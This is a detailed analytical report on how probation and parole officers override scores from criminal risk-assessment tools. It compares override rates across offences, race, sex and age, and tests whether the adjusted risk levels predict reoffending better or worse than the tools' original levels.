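In a 2016 federal study, Cohen and colleagues found that officers overrode the risk levels of 77% of people whose most serious conviction was for a sex offence, but only 5% of those whose most serious conviction was for a drug offence.

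| Most serious conviction | People | Policy override | Discretionary override | Any override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 2,268 | 75.9% | 0.7% | 76.6% |
| Firearms | 8,667 | 9.9% | 2.5% | 12.4% |
| Violence | 2,809 | 7.2% | 3.3% | 10.5% |
| White-collar | 10,963 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| Drugs | 26,865 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Immigration | 2,581 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 3.4% |

Nearly all the overrides for sex offences were policy overrides. Override rates for firearms and violent offences were slightly above the 9.4% average. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to policy too, since people convicted of these offences are more likely to fall under the category for persistent violence.

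By contrast, officers used discretionary overrides more often for people convicted of white-collar crimes than for those convicted of firearms or violent offences. This could happen even if officers didn't think fraudsters were more dangerous, because people with white-collar convictions probably have lower scores on average, which leaves more room to raise their levels. Many also owe money to victims or the court, and officers mentioned financial penalties in a tenth of all discretionary overrides.

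The sex offence policy also affected people on supervision for other crimes. Among people with sex offence policy overrides in the larger federal sample from 2012 to 2017, Cohen and colleagues classed the current conviction as a sexual offence for only 54%, a violent offence for 20%, and obstruction or escape for 12%. Some of the violent offences may have been sexual assaults, and some of the obstruction cases failures to register as a sex offender. But the policy applied to anyone classified as a sex offender, so a man on supervision for fraud could presumably start at the highest level because of a much older conviction for a sex offence.

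The gap between sex offences and other crimes is smaller in Canada. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) compared people convicted of sexual offences with those convicted of other offences in Ontario, and Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdóttir made the same comparison among young people.

| Study | Sex offences | All other offences | Ratio |
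|---|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision, 2012–2013 | 76.6% | 6.7% | 11 to 1 |
| Ontario adults | 35.1% | 15.1% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Canadian young people | 74% | 41.6% | 1.8 to 1 |

The federal policy probably explains most of the difference between the first two rows. Staff in Ontario left about two-thirds of people convicted of sex offences at their original level, so they evidently weren't applying a blanket rule. They still overrode this group more than twice as often as everyone else, which suggests staff treat sex offences as a special case even when they are free to choose.

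Wormith and colleagues found that some of the characteristics associated with a changed risk level were unrelated to the risk of reoffending. Some of these may have related to how serious a new offence would be. But if staff change levels because of characteristics unrelated to risk, some groups will get more overrides than others without being more likely to reoffend.

### Race and ethnicity in the federal system

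Officers in the 2016 federal study overrode the risk levels of 11.1% of white people and 6.4% of Black people. The rate was 5.3% for Hispanic people and 10.7% for non-Hispanic people. The study recorded race and ethnicity separately, so many Hispanic people also counted as white. The 2020 study put Hispanic people of any race in their own category, which makes the groups easier to compare. The rates below are calculated from its figures on the make-up of the whole sample and of each type of override.

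| Group | Sex offence policy | Other policy | Discretionary | Any override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.2% | 0.8% | 6.3% | 16.3% |
| Black | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| Other | 6.9% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| Men | 5.7% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| Women | 0.5% | 0.8% | 5.4% | 6.7% |

White people were more than twice as likely as Black people to have an override. The gap was 8.7 percentage points, and the sex offence policy accounted for 7.2 of them. More than half of white people's overrides came under that policy, compared with about a quarter of Black people's. Overrides also tended to raise white people's levels further, because this policy usually moved people straight to the top level.

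Much of the racial gap therefore reflects who comes under federal supervision with a sex offence on their record, and probation officers don't control that. This may also explain the high rate in the "other" group. Federal courts try serious crimes, including sex crimes, committed on many Native American reservations, while state courts handle most such crimes elsewhere.

A smaller gap remains in discretionary overrides, at 6.3% for white people and 4.8% for Black people. Sex offences probably explain some of this gap too, because officers cited a history of sex offending in about 10% of the overrides they filed as discretionary. If those overrides had the same racial mix as policy overrides, removing them would roughly halve the gap. Cohen and colleagues counted such cases as policy overrides in their 2016 study and found discretionary rates of 3.1% for white people and 2.8% for Black people.

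### Men, women and age

The difference between men and women has a similar explanation. Men's overall override rate was almost twice women's, but hardly any women had a sex offence policy override. Without that policy, women's rate would have been slightly higher than men's, at 6.2% compared with 5.8%.

People with overrides were also older, averaging 43 years, compared with 40 for the whole sample. The average was 45 for sex offence policy overrides and 42 for discretionary ones. Older people get fewer points for age on the PCRA, so they are more likely to have low scores that an override can raise. Officers may also give age less weight than the tool does, and so doubt low scores like that of the 51-year-old in the COMPAS guide.

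Officers rarely used the policy override for young people with long criminal records. It accounted for 0.3% of policy overrides in the 2016 study, or about a dozen people.

### How to compare groups

The override rates so far are raw rates, meaning the share of a whole group whose levels staff changed. They show how many people in the group are affected, but not whether staff treat similar people differently. Groups differ in their original levels, and staff can't raise someone who is already at the top. Take two invented groups and a tool with only two levels, low and high:

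| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who scored low | 800 | 400 |
| Low scorers whose levels staff raised | 80 (10%) | 60 (15%) |
| Share of the whole group raised | 8% | 6% |

Group B has the lower raw override rate, although staff raised its low scorers one and a half times as often as the other group's. Comparing people with the same original risk level reveals this difference. It also helps to count upward and downward overrides separately, because a group with an average override rate could get most of the increases and few of the reductions.

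The same problem affects the federal discretionary rates. In the 2016 study, officers made discretionary overrides for 4.3% of people who scored low, 2.6% at low/moderate, 1.9% at moderate and 0.2% at high. Suppose that they treated everyone at the same level alike, and that two groups had these invented mixes of scores:

| | Low | Low/moderate | Moderate | High | Discretionary rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
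| Group with lower scores | 40% | 40% | 16% | 4% | 3.1% |
| Group with higher scores | 28% | 40% | 23% | 9% | 2.7% |

The gap between these groups is about as large as the actual gap between white and Black people, so a modest difference in scores could produce the actual gap without any difference in treatment. If Black people's scores were higher than white people's by more than this, officers may even have overridden Black people more often than white people at the same risk level. Settling the question would require override rates by race at each original risk level.

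Researchers can also use regression to compare people who are alike in several ways, such as score, age and offence. The result depends on what they control for. In the federal system, controlling for sex offences would probably remove most of the gap between white and Black people. That comparison would be right for judging whether individual officers were biased but not for judging the effect of the policy, because white people would still be more likely to start supervision at the highest level.

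Controls can also hide double counting, which means raising someone's level because of a factor that the score already includes. In their study of young people in urban Quebec, Parent and colleagues found that staff were more likely to raise the levels of those with worse scores for criminal history, friends, personality and behaviour, or attitudes. All of these already count towards the YLS/CMI total. Suppose one group has more recorded offences, perhaps because police patrol its neighbourhoods more heavily. Its scores will be higher, and staff who react to the same records will also raise its levels more often. A regression that controls for criminal history could find no difference between the groups, even though controlling for it does not justify the second increase.

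### Georgia, Ontario and Indigenous people

In Georgia, officers made upward overrides more often for Black people than for white people. Assamidanov and Powell analysed parole data that classified everyone as Black or white. White people made up 42% of the sample, 43% of those whose officers followed the recommendation and 42% of those whose levels officers lowered, but only 35% of those whose levels officers raised.

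These are shares of each outcome, so they have to be converted into rates for each group. The result depends on how many overrides were upward, and the paper's own totals conflict:

| | Levels raised | Levels lowered |
|---|---|---|
| White, using the breakdown by recommended level | 9.4% | 15.0% |
| Black, using the breakdown by recommended level | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| White, using the summary figures | 12.6% | 11.3% |
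| Black, using the summary figures | 16.7% | 11.2% |

With either set of totals, officers were about a third more likely to raise a Black person's level than a white person's, but they lowered levels at about the same rate for both groups. They were also about twice as likely to raise a man's level as a woman's.

Everyone in this sample scored next to a threshold, so differences in scores matter less than in the federal data. They still matter somewhat, because officers couldn't raise people who already qualified for specialised supervision. If more Black people than white people already qualified, the gap among people officers could raise would be wider than the gap in the table.

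Officers may have been responding to people's records instead of their race. The people whose levels they raised had served an average of 2.5 years in prison, compared with 1.7 for those left at the recommended level. They also averaged 1.3 past arrests for violence, compared with 0.9. If Black people on parole had longer prison terms and more such arrests, this could explain some of the racial gap. But Georgia's risk score already includes both, so officers who raised levels for these reasons would be counting them twice, unless they knew something about the offences that the score leaves out. Assamidanov and Powell describe the racial difference only as a potential discrepancy in treatment, which is reasonable for a comparison of averages.

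In Ontario, Orton and colleagues found that the use of overrides varied by race, gender and offence. These differences shouldn't be interpreted separately, as the federal data show. If staff override scores more often in sex offence cases, they will also override men's scores more often, along with those of any racial group that has more of these cases, even if they pay no attention to race or gender.

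In *The predictive validity of the LS/CMI with Aboriginal offenders in Canada*, Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2015) compared 1,692 Aboriginal people with 24,758 non-Aboriginal people. According to Cohen and colleagues, risk levels adjusted by staff predicted general and violent reoffending significantly worse than the original levels in both groups. One argument for discretion is that staff could correct a tool that misjudges a minority, such as one that treats the effects of poverty as signs of risk. If staff did correct some mistakes about Aboriginal people in this study, they introduced more errors than they removed.

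### Whether overrides narrow the gaps

Staff discretion doesn't reliably narrow the gaps that scores produce between groups. Federal overrides as a whole may have narrowed the gap between Black and white people, but mainly because of the sex offence policy. That policy raised the levels of about 2% of Black people and 9% of white people, nearly all of them to high. If, for example, 20% of Black people and 10% of white people had scored high, the policy would have raised those shares to about 22% and 19%, narrowing the gap from 10 percentage points to 3.

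The gap in this example shrinks because more white people, and a few more Black people, get the most intensive supervision. No Black person gets less supervision. Overrides could also narrow a gap by lowering the supervision levels of people whose scores overstate their risk, but federal officers almost never did this. Even if every downward override had gone to a Black person, fewer than 0.3% of the Black people in the sample would have had one.

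Discretionary overrides had a much smaller effect on the federal gap. Their raw rates were slightly higher for white people, which would narrow the gap a little if Black people had higher scores, but the difference in rates may only reflect how much room each group had to move up.

In Georgia, officers' discretion raised Black people's levels relative to white people's. On the more plausible set of totals, officers lowered levels more often than they raised them in both groups, but the share lowered exceeded the share raised by 5.6 percentage points for white people and 2.4 for Black people. If Black people already had higher recommended levels, overrides widened the gap.

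Research on the wider effects of risk tools is more reassuring, but it doesn't isolate the effect of overrides. The review *Disparate Impact of Risk Instruments* (2024) concluded that, overall, risk tools don't lead to harsher treatment of racial and ethnic minorities. Most of the studies concerned pretrial decisions, and their quality was low. They also examined decisions made with a tool available, which reflect both the score and how staff responded to it. If a tool widened a gap and overrides narrowed it, or the reverse, the combined effect could look harmless.

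Some tools produce almost no gap between groups before any overrides. In Pennsylvania, 41 counties use a scored tool to help decide whether to detain young people accused of new offences. The *Pennsylvania Detention Risk Assessment Instrument Revalidation Study* (2025) covers 14,222 assessments from 2020 to 2022 and found that the odds of the tool recommending detention were nearly equal across race, ethnicity and gender. If overrides of such a tool fell more heavily on one group, they would create a gap that wasn't in the tool's recommendations.

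## Whether adjusted levels predict reoffending better or worse

Most published tests have found that when staff change an instrument's risk level, the new level predicts reoffending worse than the original. A few have found no clear difference. The loss of accuracy is large among the people whose levels staff change but small across a whole caseload, because staff leave most levels unchanged.

Researchers usually test this by computing the AUC twice for the same people and the same later arrests, once with the original levels and once with the adjusted levels. Any change in the AUC therefore comes from the overrides.

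### The federal test, worked by hand

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues ran this test on the 27,480 people whose levels federal officers had changed, counting any arrest for a new offence within 24 months. Their paper gives the number of people and the arrest rate at each level, so anyone can check the result. Multiplying the two gives the number of people with an arrest:

| Level | Arrests by original level | Arrests by adjusted level |
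|---|---|---|
| Low | 894 of 12,766 (7.0%) | 17 of 175 (9.7%) |
| Low/moderate | 1,768 of 9,452 (18.7%) | 413 of 5,503 (7.5%) |
| Moderate | 1,459 of 5,229 (27.9%) | 811 of 4,801 (16.9%) |
| High | 6 of 33 (18.2%) | 2,873 of 17,001 (16.9%) |

The paper rounds its rates, so the two columns add up to slightly different totals, 4,127 and 4,114.

Using the original levels, 4,127 people had an arrest and 23,353 did not, which makes about 96.4 million pairs. Take one woman who scored low/moderate and had an arrest. She outranks the 11,872 people without an arrest who scored low, for one point each. She ties with the 7,684 at her own level, for half a point each. Her total is 11,872 + 3,842 = 15,714 points, and the 1,768 people in her position earn about 27.8 million between them. The same steps for every level give:

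| Level | Original: people × points each | Millions of points | Adjusted: people × points each | Millions of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 894 × 5,936 | 5.3 | 17 × 79 | 0.0 |
| Low/moderate | 1,768 × 15,714 | 27.8 | 413 × 2,703 | 1.1 |
| Moderate | 1,459 × 21,441 | 31.3 | 811 × 7,243 | 5.9 |
| High | 6 × 23,339.5 | 0.1 | 2,873 × 16,302 | 46.8 |
| Total points | | 64.5 | | 53.8 |
| Pairs | | 96.4 | | 96.1 |
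| AUC | | 0.67 | | 0.56 |

The risk levels predicted reoffending less well after the overrides, and chance is very unlikely to explain the fall. The 99.9% confidence intervals were 0.66 to 0.68 before the overrides and 0.55 to 0.57 after. A coin toss would score 0.5, so the overrides removed about two-thirds of the original levels' advantage over chance.

Most of the damage came from ties:

| Share of pairs in which the person with an arrest ranked | Original levels | Adjusted levels |
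|---|---|---|
| Higher (correct) | 51.5% | 32.1% |
| The same | 30.8% | 47.8% |
| Lower (wrong) | 17.7% | 20.1% |

The share of pairs in the wrong order rose only slightly. Mostly, officers assigned the same level to people whose scores had correctly separated them.

### What happened at the high level

Officers moved 17,001 people to the high risk level, 62% of everyone with an override. Of those people, 16.9% were arrested, the same rate as at the moderate level. In the 2016 federal study, 32.0% of the people who scored high and stayed there were arrested within only 12 months.

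The rate was low because the group combined people who had scored at different levels. About 6,000 of the 17,001 had scored low, 5,800 low/moderate and 5,100 moderate. If the people from each level had been arrested at the average rate for everyone overridden from that level, the group's arrest rate would have been about 17.3%. The actual rate was slightly lower, but it should have been higher if officers had moved only the riskiest low scorers to the top level and the others up a step or two.

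The sex offence policy could be to blame, since it sent nearly everyone to the top whatever their score. But discretionary overrides show much the same pattern, even though officers decided for themselves how far to move each person:

| Level after a discretionary override | Arrest rate expected from original levels alone | Actual arrest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low/moderate | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 17.7% | 18.1% |
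| High | 21.5% | 21.7% |

How far an officer raised someone's level therefore added almost nothing to what the original level had already shown about that person's risk. This finding concerns only how officers sorted the people they had decided to override, so it doesn't settle whether they picked the right people.

The result was different for the 175 people whom officers lowered to low. Their arrest rate was 9.7%, compared with an expected rate of more than 20% based on their original levels. Officers may have recognised people who were safer than their scores indicated, which fits the idea that a broken leg is easier to find when lowering a level than when raising one. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on 17 arrests and the expected rate comes mainly from people whose levels officers raised, who may have been riskier than others with the same score.

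### Sex offence, other policy and discretionary overrides

The loss of accuracy varied greatly by type of override:

| Type of override | People | Original AUC | Adjusted AUC | Arrest rate at adjusted moderate | Arrest rate at adjusted high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 10.8% | 13.8% |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 15.4% | 28.5% |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 18.1% | 21.7% |

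The sex offence policy erased nearly all the information in the original levels, because 93% of the people under it ended up at high, and a rule that gives everyone the same level has an AUC of exactly 0.5. But the original levels worked well for this group. Among people with these overrides, 25.0% of those who had scored moderate were arrested, nearly four times the 6.5% of those who had scored low.

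Cohen and colleagues cite research in which the PCRA predicted both general and violent reoffending by people convicted of sex offences. Federal officials had earlier doubted that a general tool could do this, a view Cohen and colleagues describe as unproven.

The other policy overrides reduced predictive accuracy the least. The fall in the AUC was statistically significant but small. People with these overrides had the highest overall arrest rate of the three groups, at 23.8%, and those whom officers moved to high risk had more arrests than those they moved to moderate risk.

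Discretionary overrides reduced accuracy less than the sex offence policy did, partly because officers usually moved low scorers up only one level, which preserved more of the original ranking. Accuracy falls when officers move some people further than others without good reason, or when people who are moved up reach the same level as people already near the top.

### Tests in Canada and Ohio

Three studies from Ontario reached similar results. In 2012, Wormith and colleagues examined 1,905 people convicted of sex offences and 24,245 convicted of other crimes. For the people convicted of sex offences, the LS/CMI had an AUC of 0.77 for any reoffending and 0.74 each for violent and sexual reoffending. Overrides made prediction worse on every measure. Accuracy fell most for people convicted of sex offences, because staff raised their risk levels too far.

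The 2015 study of Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people measured accuracy with correlations between risk level and reoffending instead of the AUC. In 2021, Orton and colleagues compared how well total scores, original levels and adjusted levels predicted reoffending, and the adjusted levels generally did worst.

These three results are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. The 2012 and 2015 studies covered 26,150 and 26,450 people, so they probably drew on much the same cohort. Wormith worked on all three and, as the 2021 paper discloses, received royalties from LS/CMI sales. Two of the federal study's four authors worked for the agency that runs the PCRA, and one of them, Lowenkamp, had helped develop it. People with a stake in a tool may prefer to find that its scores predict reoffending better than staff do. However, readers can check the federal study's arithmetic, and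 researchers in Quebec, using their own data, also found no benefit from overrides.

Most overrides in Guay and Parent's study of Quebec adults were downward, yet the AUC still fell among the 237 people whose levels staff changed. Excessive caution therefore can't be the whole explanation for poor overrides, although the group is small. This finding also complicates the encouraging federal result for downward overrides.

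Overrides were much more common among young people in urban Quebec, where staff changed almost a third of risk levels. Parent and colleagues found that these changes did not improve prediction. With so many overrides, an improvement should have been visible if staff had often known something important that the YLS/CMI missed.

*Predictive validity of the youth level of service/case management inventory* (Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdóttir, 2016) compared 204 young Canadians who had committed sexual offences with 185 who had committed other offences. In both groups, overrides made the YLS/CMI levels less accurate at predicting violent, non-violent and sexual reoffending.

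The Ohio result is the least clear. McCafferty's 2015 study tested original and adjusted levels against three measures of reoffending in a weighted sample of 11,008 young people. Both sets of levels predicted all three measures. The adjusted levels did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Staff had changed only 7% of the levels, so even a real loss of accuracy in those cases would be hard to detect. The finding is compatible with a small loss or no effect.

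*Validation and examination of the Ohio Youth Assessment System* tested the same tool on 3,235 young people in one large Midwestern county court. In this sample, overrides made the tool significantly less accurate at predicting new court petitions. The tool also predicted general reoffending better for young people with sex offences than for others, so the usual reason for overriding it in sex offence cases did not apply.

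### The 2025 meta-analysis

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025), in the journal *Psychology, Public Policy, and Law*, brings together 21 studies of eight tools, covering both adults and young people. The search included unpublished and government research as well as journal articles, which helps because journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. It excluded work in languages other than English.

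The researchers pooled the studies that had analysed people with overrides separately:

| | Pooled AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the override | 0.674 | 0.638 to 0.711 |
| After the override | 0.593 | 0.540 to 0.646 |

On average, overrides removed almost half of the original risk levels' advantage over chance. The adjusted levels still predicted reoffending better than chance, since their whole interval is above 0.5.

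The difference could still be real even though the intervals overlap slightly, between 0.638 and 0.646. Each study measured the same people before and after overrides, so a tool that worked unusually well in one place probably had a higher AUC both times. Separate intervals don't account for this correlation, which makes the comparison look less certain than it is.

The pooled figure for original levels is fairly low, and the federal figure of 0.67 is also low compared with the AUCs of 0.709 or more that the PCRA's developers found. One explanation favourable to staff is that they override the cases in which the score is least reliable. The federal group also had a narrow range of scores, which usually lowers a tool's AUC. Only 33 of the 27,480 people with federal overrides had scored high. Grouping scores into four levels lowers the AUC further.

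### Accuracy across a whole caseload

Testing predictions only on people with overrides can make good overrides look bad. Suppose officers move 200 people to high, where the usual reoffending rate is 40%. Half of them scored low and reoffend at 38%, while the other half scored moderate and reoffend at 42%. These are good overrides, particularly for the low scorers. But the AUC among the 200 falls from 0.52 to 0.50, because everyone is now at the same level. The calculation leaves out the people who stayed at low or moderate, whom the 200 now correctly rank above.

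This objection could reverse the finding. However, the Ontario studies compared original and adjusted levels across whole caseloads, including the large majority of people whose levels had not changed, and the adjusted levels still predicted reoffending less accurately.

A rough calculation gives the same result for the federal system. It takes the 12-month arrest rates that the 2016 federal study reported for people without overrides and raises them by about half, so that the total matches the 18.9% of the 2020 sample who were arrested within 24 months. The estimated 24-month rates are about 6% at low risk, 16% at low/moderate, 31% at moderate and 47% at high.

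| Federal caseload of 259,571 people | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|
| Original levels | 0.714 |
| After discretionary overrides only | 0.708 |
| After sex offence policy overrides only | 0.694 |
| After all overrides | 0.688 |

The overall loss is about 0.026, roughly a quarter of the loss among the people with overrides. The exact values depend on the estimated arrest rates, but scaling those rates in another reasonable way changes the loss little. The sex offence policy accounts for about three-quarters of the overall loss. Discretionary overrides alone produce a loss of less than 0.01, which is too small to make the levels noticeably less useful across a caseload, but there is no sign of a benefit either.

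Moving a group to another risk level reduces squared error only if the group's true risk is past the break-even rate, the midpoint between the two levels' rates. Between low and low/moderate, that midpoint is about 11%. The people in the low/moderate group after a discretionary override, nearly all of whom officers had raised from low, had an arrest rate of 7.6%. They were a little riskier than the average low scorer but still closer to low than to low/moderate. The people whom officers lowered to low had a rate of 9.7%, which is slightly below the midpoint and so narrowly supports lowering them.

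An agency could therefore report an acceptable AUC for its adjusted levels even if many of its overrides are mistakes, because most of the people included in that figure never had an override. When an override wrongly moves a low scorer straight to high, the error for that person is as large as the scale allows, however accurate everyone else's level is.

### Whether closer supervision hides correct predictions

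An officer might raise a man's risk level to high, see him more often and get him into treatment, and so prevent an offence. Researchers would then count the high rating as a mistaken prediction. This is a serious objection to the test because the adjusted level changes the supervision people receive while researchers are counting their arrests.

Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% for both the original and the adjusted levels. But that isn't evidence against it, because both figures describe the same people and the same arrests. They would be equal however the researchers sorted people into levels, whether or not closer supervision prevented any offences.

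A better reply is to work out how effective the supervision would have to be. Suppose that it halved arrests among the people whom officers moved to high, by the same proportion whatever their original level. Without it, there would have been about 2,900 more arrests. Adding these back gives:

| | Original levels | Adjusted levels |
|---|---|---|
| AUC among people with overrides | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Estimated AUC across the whole caseload | 0.712 | 0.709 |

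The original levels would still predict much better than the adjusted levels among people with overrides, but the two would be nearly equal across the whole caseload. Closer supervision would therefore have to prevent somewhat more than half of all arrests among people with overrides before the overrides improved the federal levels overall.

An effect that large would be surprising, because in the 2016 data moving from low to high meant only about two more contacts a month, though the extra treatment that often came with the move might do more. A smaller preventive effect is plausible and would mean that the published figures exaggerate the loss of accuracy. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with similar people whose levels officers did not change.

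Supervision could also work better for some people than for others. If it prevented most offences by low scorers and very few by moderate scorers, the original levels would appear to predict reoffending better than they do. The risk principle of the RNR model implies a pattern closer to the opposite.

Closer supervision can also uncover offences. If an officer finds a gun on a home visit, for example, the arrest that follows makes her prediction look correct. This would raise the arrest rate among people placed at the high level and make the adjusted levels look more accurate than they are. The federal study reduces the problem by leaving out arrests for technical violations, but it still counts new offences that came to light only because of the extra supervision.

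### Undetected offences

Arrests are an imperfect record of reoffending, because the police miss many offences and sometimes arrest people who have done nothing wrong. If these errors are equally common among people at every level, they pull both AUCs towards 0.5 and shrink the gap between them, but they don't make the worse set of levels look like the better one.

Errors that follow a pattern are harder to dismiss. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, the people who live there will have more past arrests, which raises their scores, and more new arrests, which makes those scores look accurate. The measured accuracy of the original levels would then partly reflect where the police patrol. If officers were correcting for this bias, the original levels' true advantage over the adjusted ones could be smaller than it appears, or even reversed if the bias were large enough. There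 is little sign that they were, since staff in urban Quebec tended to raise levels in response to criminal histories that the scores already counted.

Many victims of sexual offences never report them, so the true reoffending rate of people with sex offence policy overrides could be much higher than their arrest rate of 13.6%. Arrest data can't rule out that it is far above the rate for other people with the same scores, in which case raising the whole group's risk levels might improve prediction across the caseload.

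But counting unrecorded offences would not make the policy accurate within the group. Because it placed 93% of these people at one level, its AUC among them would be close to 0.5 on almost any measure of reoffending, even a perfect one. These people also differed a great deal in their recorded risk, and nothing suggests that their unrecorded offences were spread evenly enough to make treating them alike the best available prediction.

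### Serious offences

The federal test counts an arrest for shoplifting the same as an arrest for murder. Officers who accept more reoffending for minor offences to catch a few serious cases would do badly on it, even if they found those cases. A fairer test of overrides based on fear of serious harm would count only serious offences.

In several studies, overrides did not improve predictions of violent or sexual reoffending. In Ontario, they made these predictions less accurate, as they did for reoffending in general. The study of young Canadians found the same. Violent and sexual reoffending are much rarer than reoffending in general, so the estimates for them are less certain. In the 2012 Ontario study, 3.73% of the people convicted of sex offences, or about 71 people, committed another sex offence.

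*Years of Predicting Dangerously* reviewed five studies that compared actuarial predictions of sexual reoffending with predictions that clinicians had adjusted. The adjustments did not increase accuracy and often reduced it. The review concerned sexually violent predators, a legal category that some American states use to detain people after their sentences end. These assessments differ from a probation officer's routine work, but they concern the kind of offence that the federal policy was meant to prevent.

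The AUC can't test a decision to supervise someone closely because a new offence, though unlikely, would do great harm.

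## Whether overrides change what people go on to do

If Dale's officer raises his risk level from low to high because of his threat, and Dale then goes two years without an arrest, no one can tell from his record whether he never meant to carry out the threat or the extra checks stopped him.

The same problem arises with groups. Researchers can compare people whose levels officers raised with people who had the same original level and kept it. The gap between their arrest rates has two parts:

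gap in arrest rates = difference in risk before the override + effect of closer supervision

The first part shows whether officers spotted risk that the score did not capture, and the second shows whether closer supervision reduced it. Suppose the people whose risk level officers raised had a 12% risk of arrest, everyone else had a 7% risk, and closer supervision brought the 12% down to 7%. Both groups would then have the same risk, so the gap would be zero. It would also be zero if officers chose people no riskier than the rest and the supervision had no effect.

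### Supervision and arrests after federal overrides

Federal overrides did change how officers supervised people. Cohen and colleagues found in 2016 that a move from low to high came with about two extra contacts a month, only about half of them with the person under supervision. Personal contacts averaged 1.8 a month compared with 0.7, and contacts with employers, relatives and others averaged 1.4 compared with 0.3.

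Treatment was about twice as common among low scorers with discretionary overrides as among low scorers without an override. Among people who had scored moderate, the rates were almost the same (42% compared with 40%).

Arrest rates over the next 12 months hardly differed:

| Original level | No override | Raised one level | Raised two levels | Raised three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
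| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 12.6% | 10.8% | – |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% | – | – |

People whose risk level officers raised reoffended at about the rate for their original level, however large the increase. Arrests for violence followed the same pattern. Among people who scored low, the rate was 0.6% both for those officers left at low and for those they moved to high.

Most of the people moved to high were probably about as risky as their scores indicated, and the extra supervision probably made little difference to their arrests. Effective supervision could in principle also explain why each group's arrest rate almost exactly matched the rate for its original level. But if these people had been as risky as those who scored high, 32% of them would have had an arrest without the extra supervision. The supervision would then have had to prevent about 87% of arrests among the former low scorers,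 66% among the low/moderate scorers and 34% among the moderate scorers. It would be a strange coincidence if such different effects brought every group back to its original level's rate.

A smaller effect is harder to rule out. The low scorers whom officers moved to high might have had a 6% risk of arrest, which closer supervision might have reduced to 4%. That group had 1,272 people, so chance alone could shift its arrest rate by about a percentage point in either direction.

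Officers lowered only 62 people from low/moderate to low. These people averaged 1.0 contacts a month, compared with 1.7 for those who stayed at low/moderate, and four of them (6.5%) were arrested. Less supervision did them no obvious harm, but four arrests are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### The matched federal comparison

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by matching people. They estimated each person's chance of an override from their scores on each part of the PCRA, their age, race, sex and federal district. They then paired people who had an override with people who had almost the same estimated chance but no override. The 25,180 pairs included 92% of the people with overrides. The two groups were very similar on these measures, with average PCRA scores of about 6.5 and average ages of about 42.6.

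The researchers did not match people by type of conviction, because too many people convicted of sex offences would have had no match. Someone with a sex offence override could therefore be matched with someone on supervision for selling drugs.

The main result is that, among people at the same adjusted level, the odds of an arrest within 24 months were 57% lower for those with an override than for those without one (an odds ratio of 0.43). Odds are the share of people arrested divided by the share not arrested, so a 20% arrest rate means odds of 0.25.

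This doesn't mean that overrides reduced reoffending, because the model controls for the adjusted level and so doesn't compare people with their own matches. Suppose officers raise 100 low scorers to high, and 7 of them are arrested. Their matches, another 100 low scorers, stay at low, and 7 of them are also arrested. The overrides have made no difference, but the model compares the first group with people rated high because they scored high, 40% of whom are arrested. The resulting odds ratio is 0.11, which looks like a large benefit.

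The ratio of 0.43 therefore confirms in another way that adjusted levels predict reoffending poorly, because people whom officers raise to a level reoffend less than people who scored at that level. The ratio was 0.30 for sex offence policy overrides and 0.49 for discretionary ones. We would expect this order if the ratio mostly reflects how far officers moved people, since the sex offence policy moved them furthest.

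Cohen and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that officers were wrong to expect more reoffending from the people whose risk level they raised. That doesn't follow either, since those people could have been riskier than their matches and still less risky than people who scored high.

The published odds allow a rough version of the more useful comparison, between people with overrides and matched people at the same original level:

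| Original level | Any override | Matched people, estimated | Discretionary override | Matched people, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 6% | 7.4% | 6.5% |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 18% | 20.6% | 17% |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 29% | 29.3% | 27% |

People with overrides were arrested about as often as similar people without them, though slightly more often after discretionary overrides. Officers may have spotted a little extra risk that closer supervision didn't remove, or closer supervision may have brought more offences to light. These estimates could be off by a point or two because the paper rounds its odds, and the figures for overrides include the few people who had no match.

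### Less reoffending after upward overrides in Georgia

One study reached a more favourable conclusion. In an October 2023 working paper, Assamidanov and Powell reported that upward overrides reduced reoffending among people on parole in Georgia, while downward overrides had no detectable effect. Powell worked for the agency that supervises parole there.

Everyone in the study had a score next to a threshold between supervision levels, and the researchers counted any new arrest for a felony or misdemeanour within three years. People whom officers moved to a higher level had an arrest rate 7.4 percentage points lower than people who stayed at the recommended level. With controls for various characteristics, the gap was between 5.2 and 8.0 points. For people moved to a lower level, the estimates ranged from 1.5 points higher to 1.1 points lower, and none was statistically significant.

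The argument that overrides caused these gaps rests partly on the claim that Georgia assigned parole officers at random. The paper doesn't explain how this worked. Even random assignment wouldn't make the overrides random, because officers would still choose whose levels to raise. It would have helped if the researchers had compared officers who often raise levels with officers who rarely do, but their main equation contains no information about the officer.

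The thresholds don't solve the problem, because the study compares people with and without overrides, who can differ a great deal even at the same score. Comparing everyone just below a threshold with everyone just above it could show what the recommended level does. People who score 5 and people who score 6 are probably much alike, and a check in the paper's appendix supports this. Officers also had little chance to move a score across a threshold if Georgia was still using the system that *Developing and Implementing Automated Risk Assessments in Parole* (Meredith, Speir and Johnson, 2007) describes, in which software calculated scores from prison and parole records.

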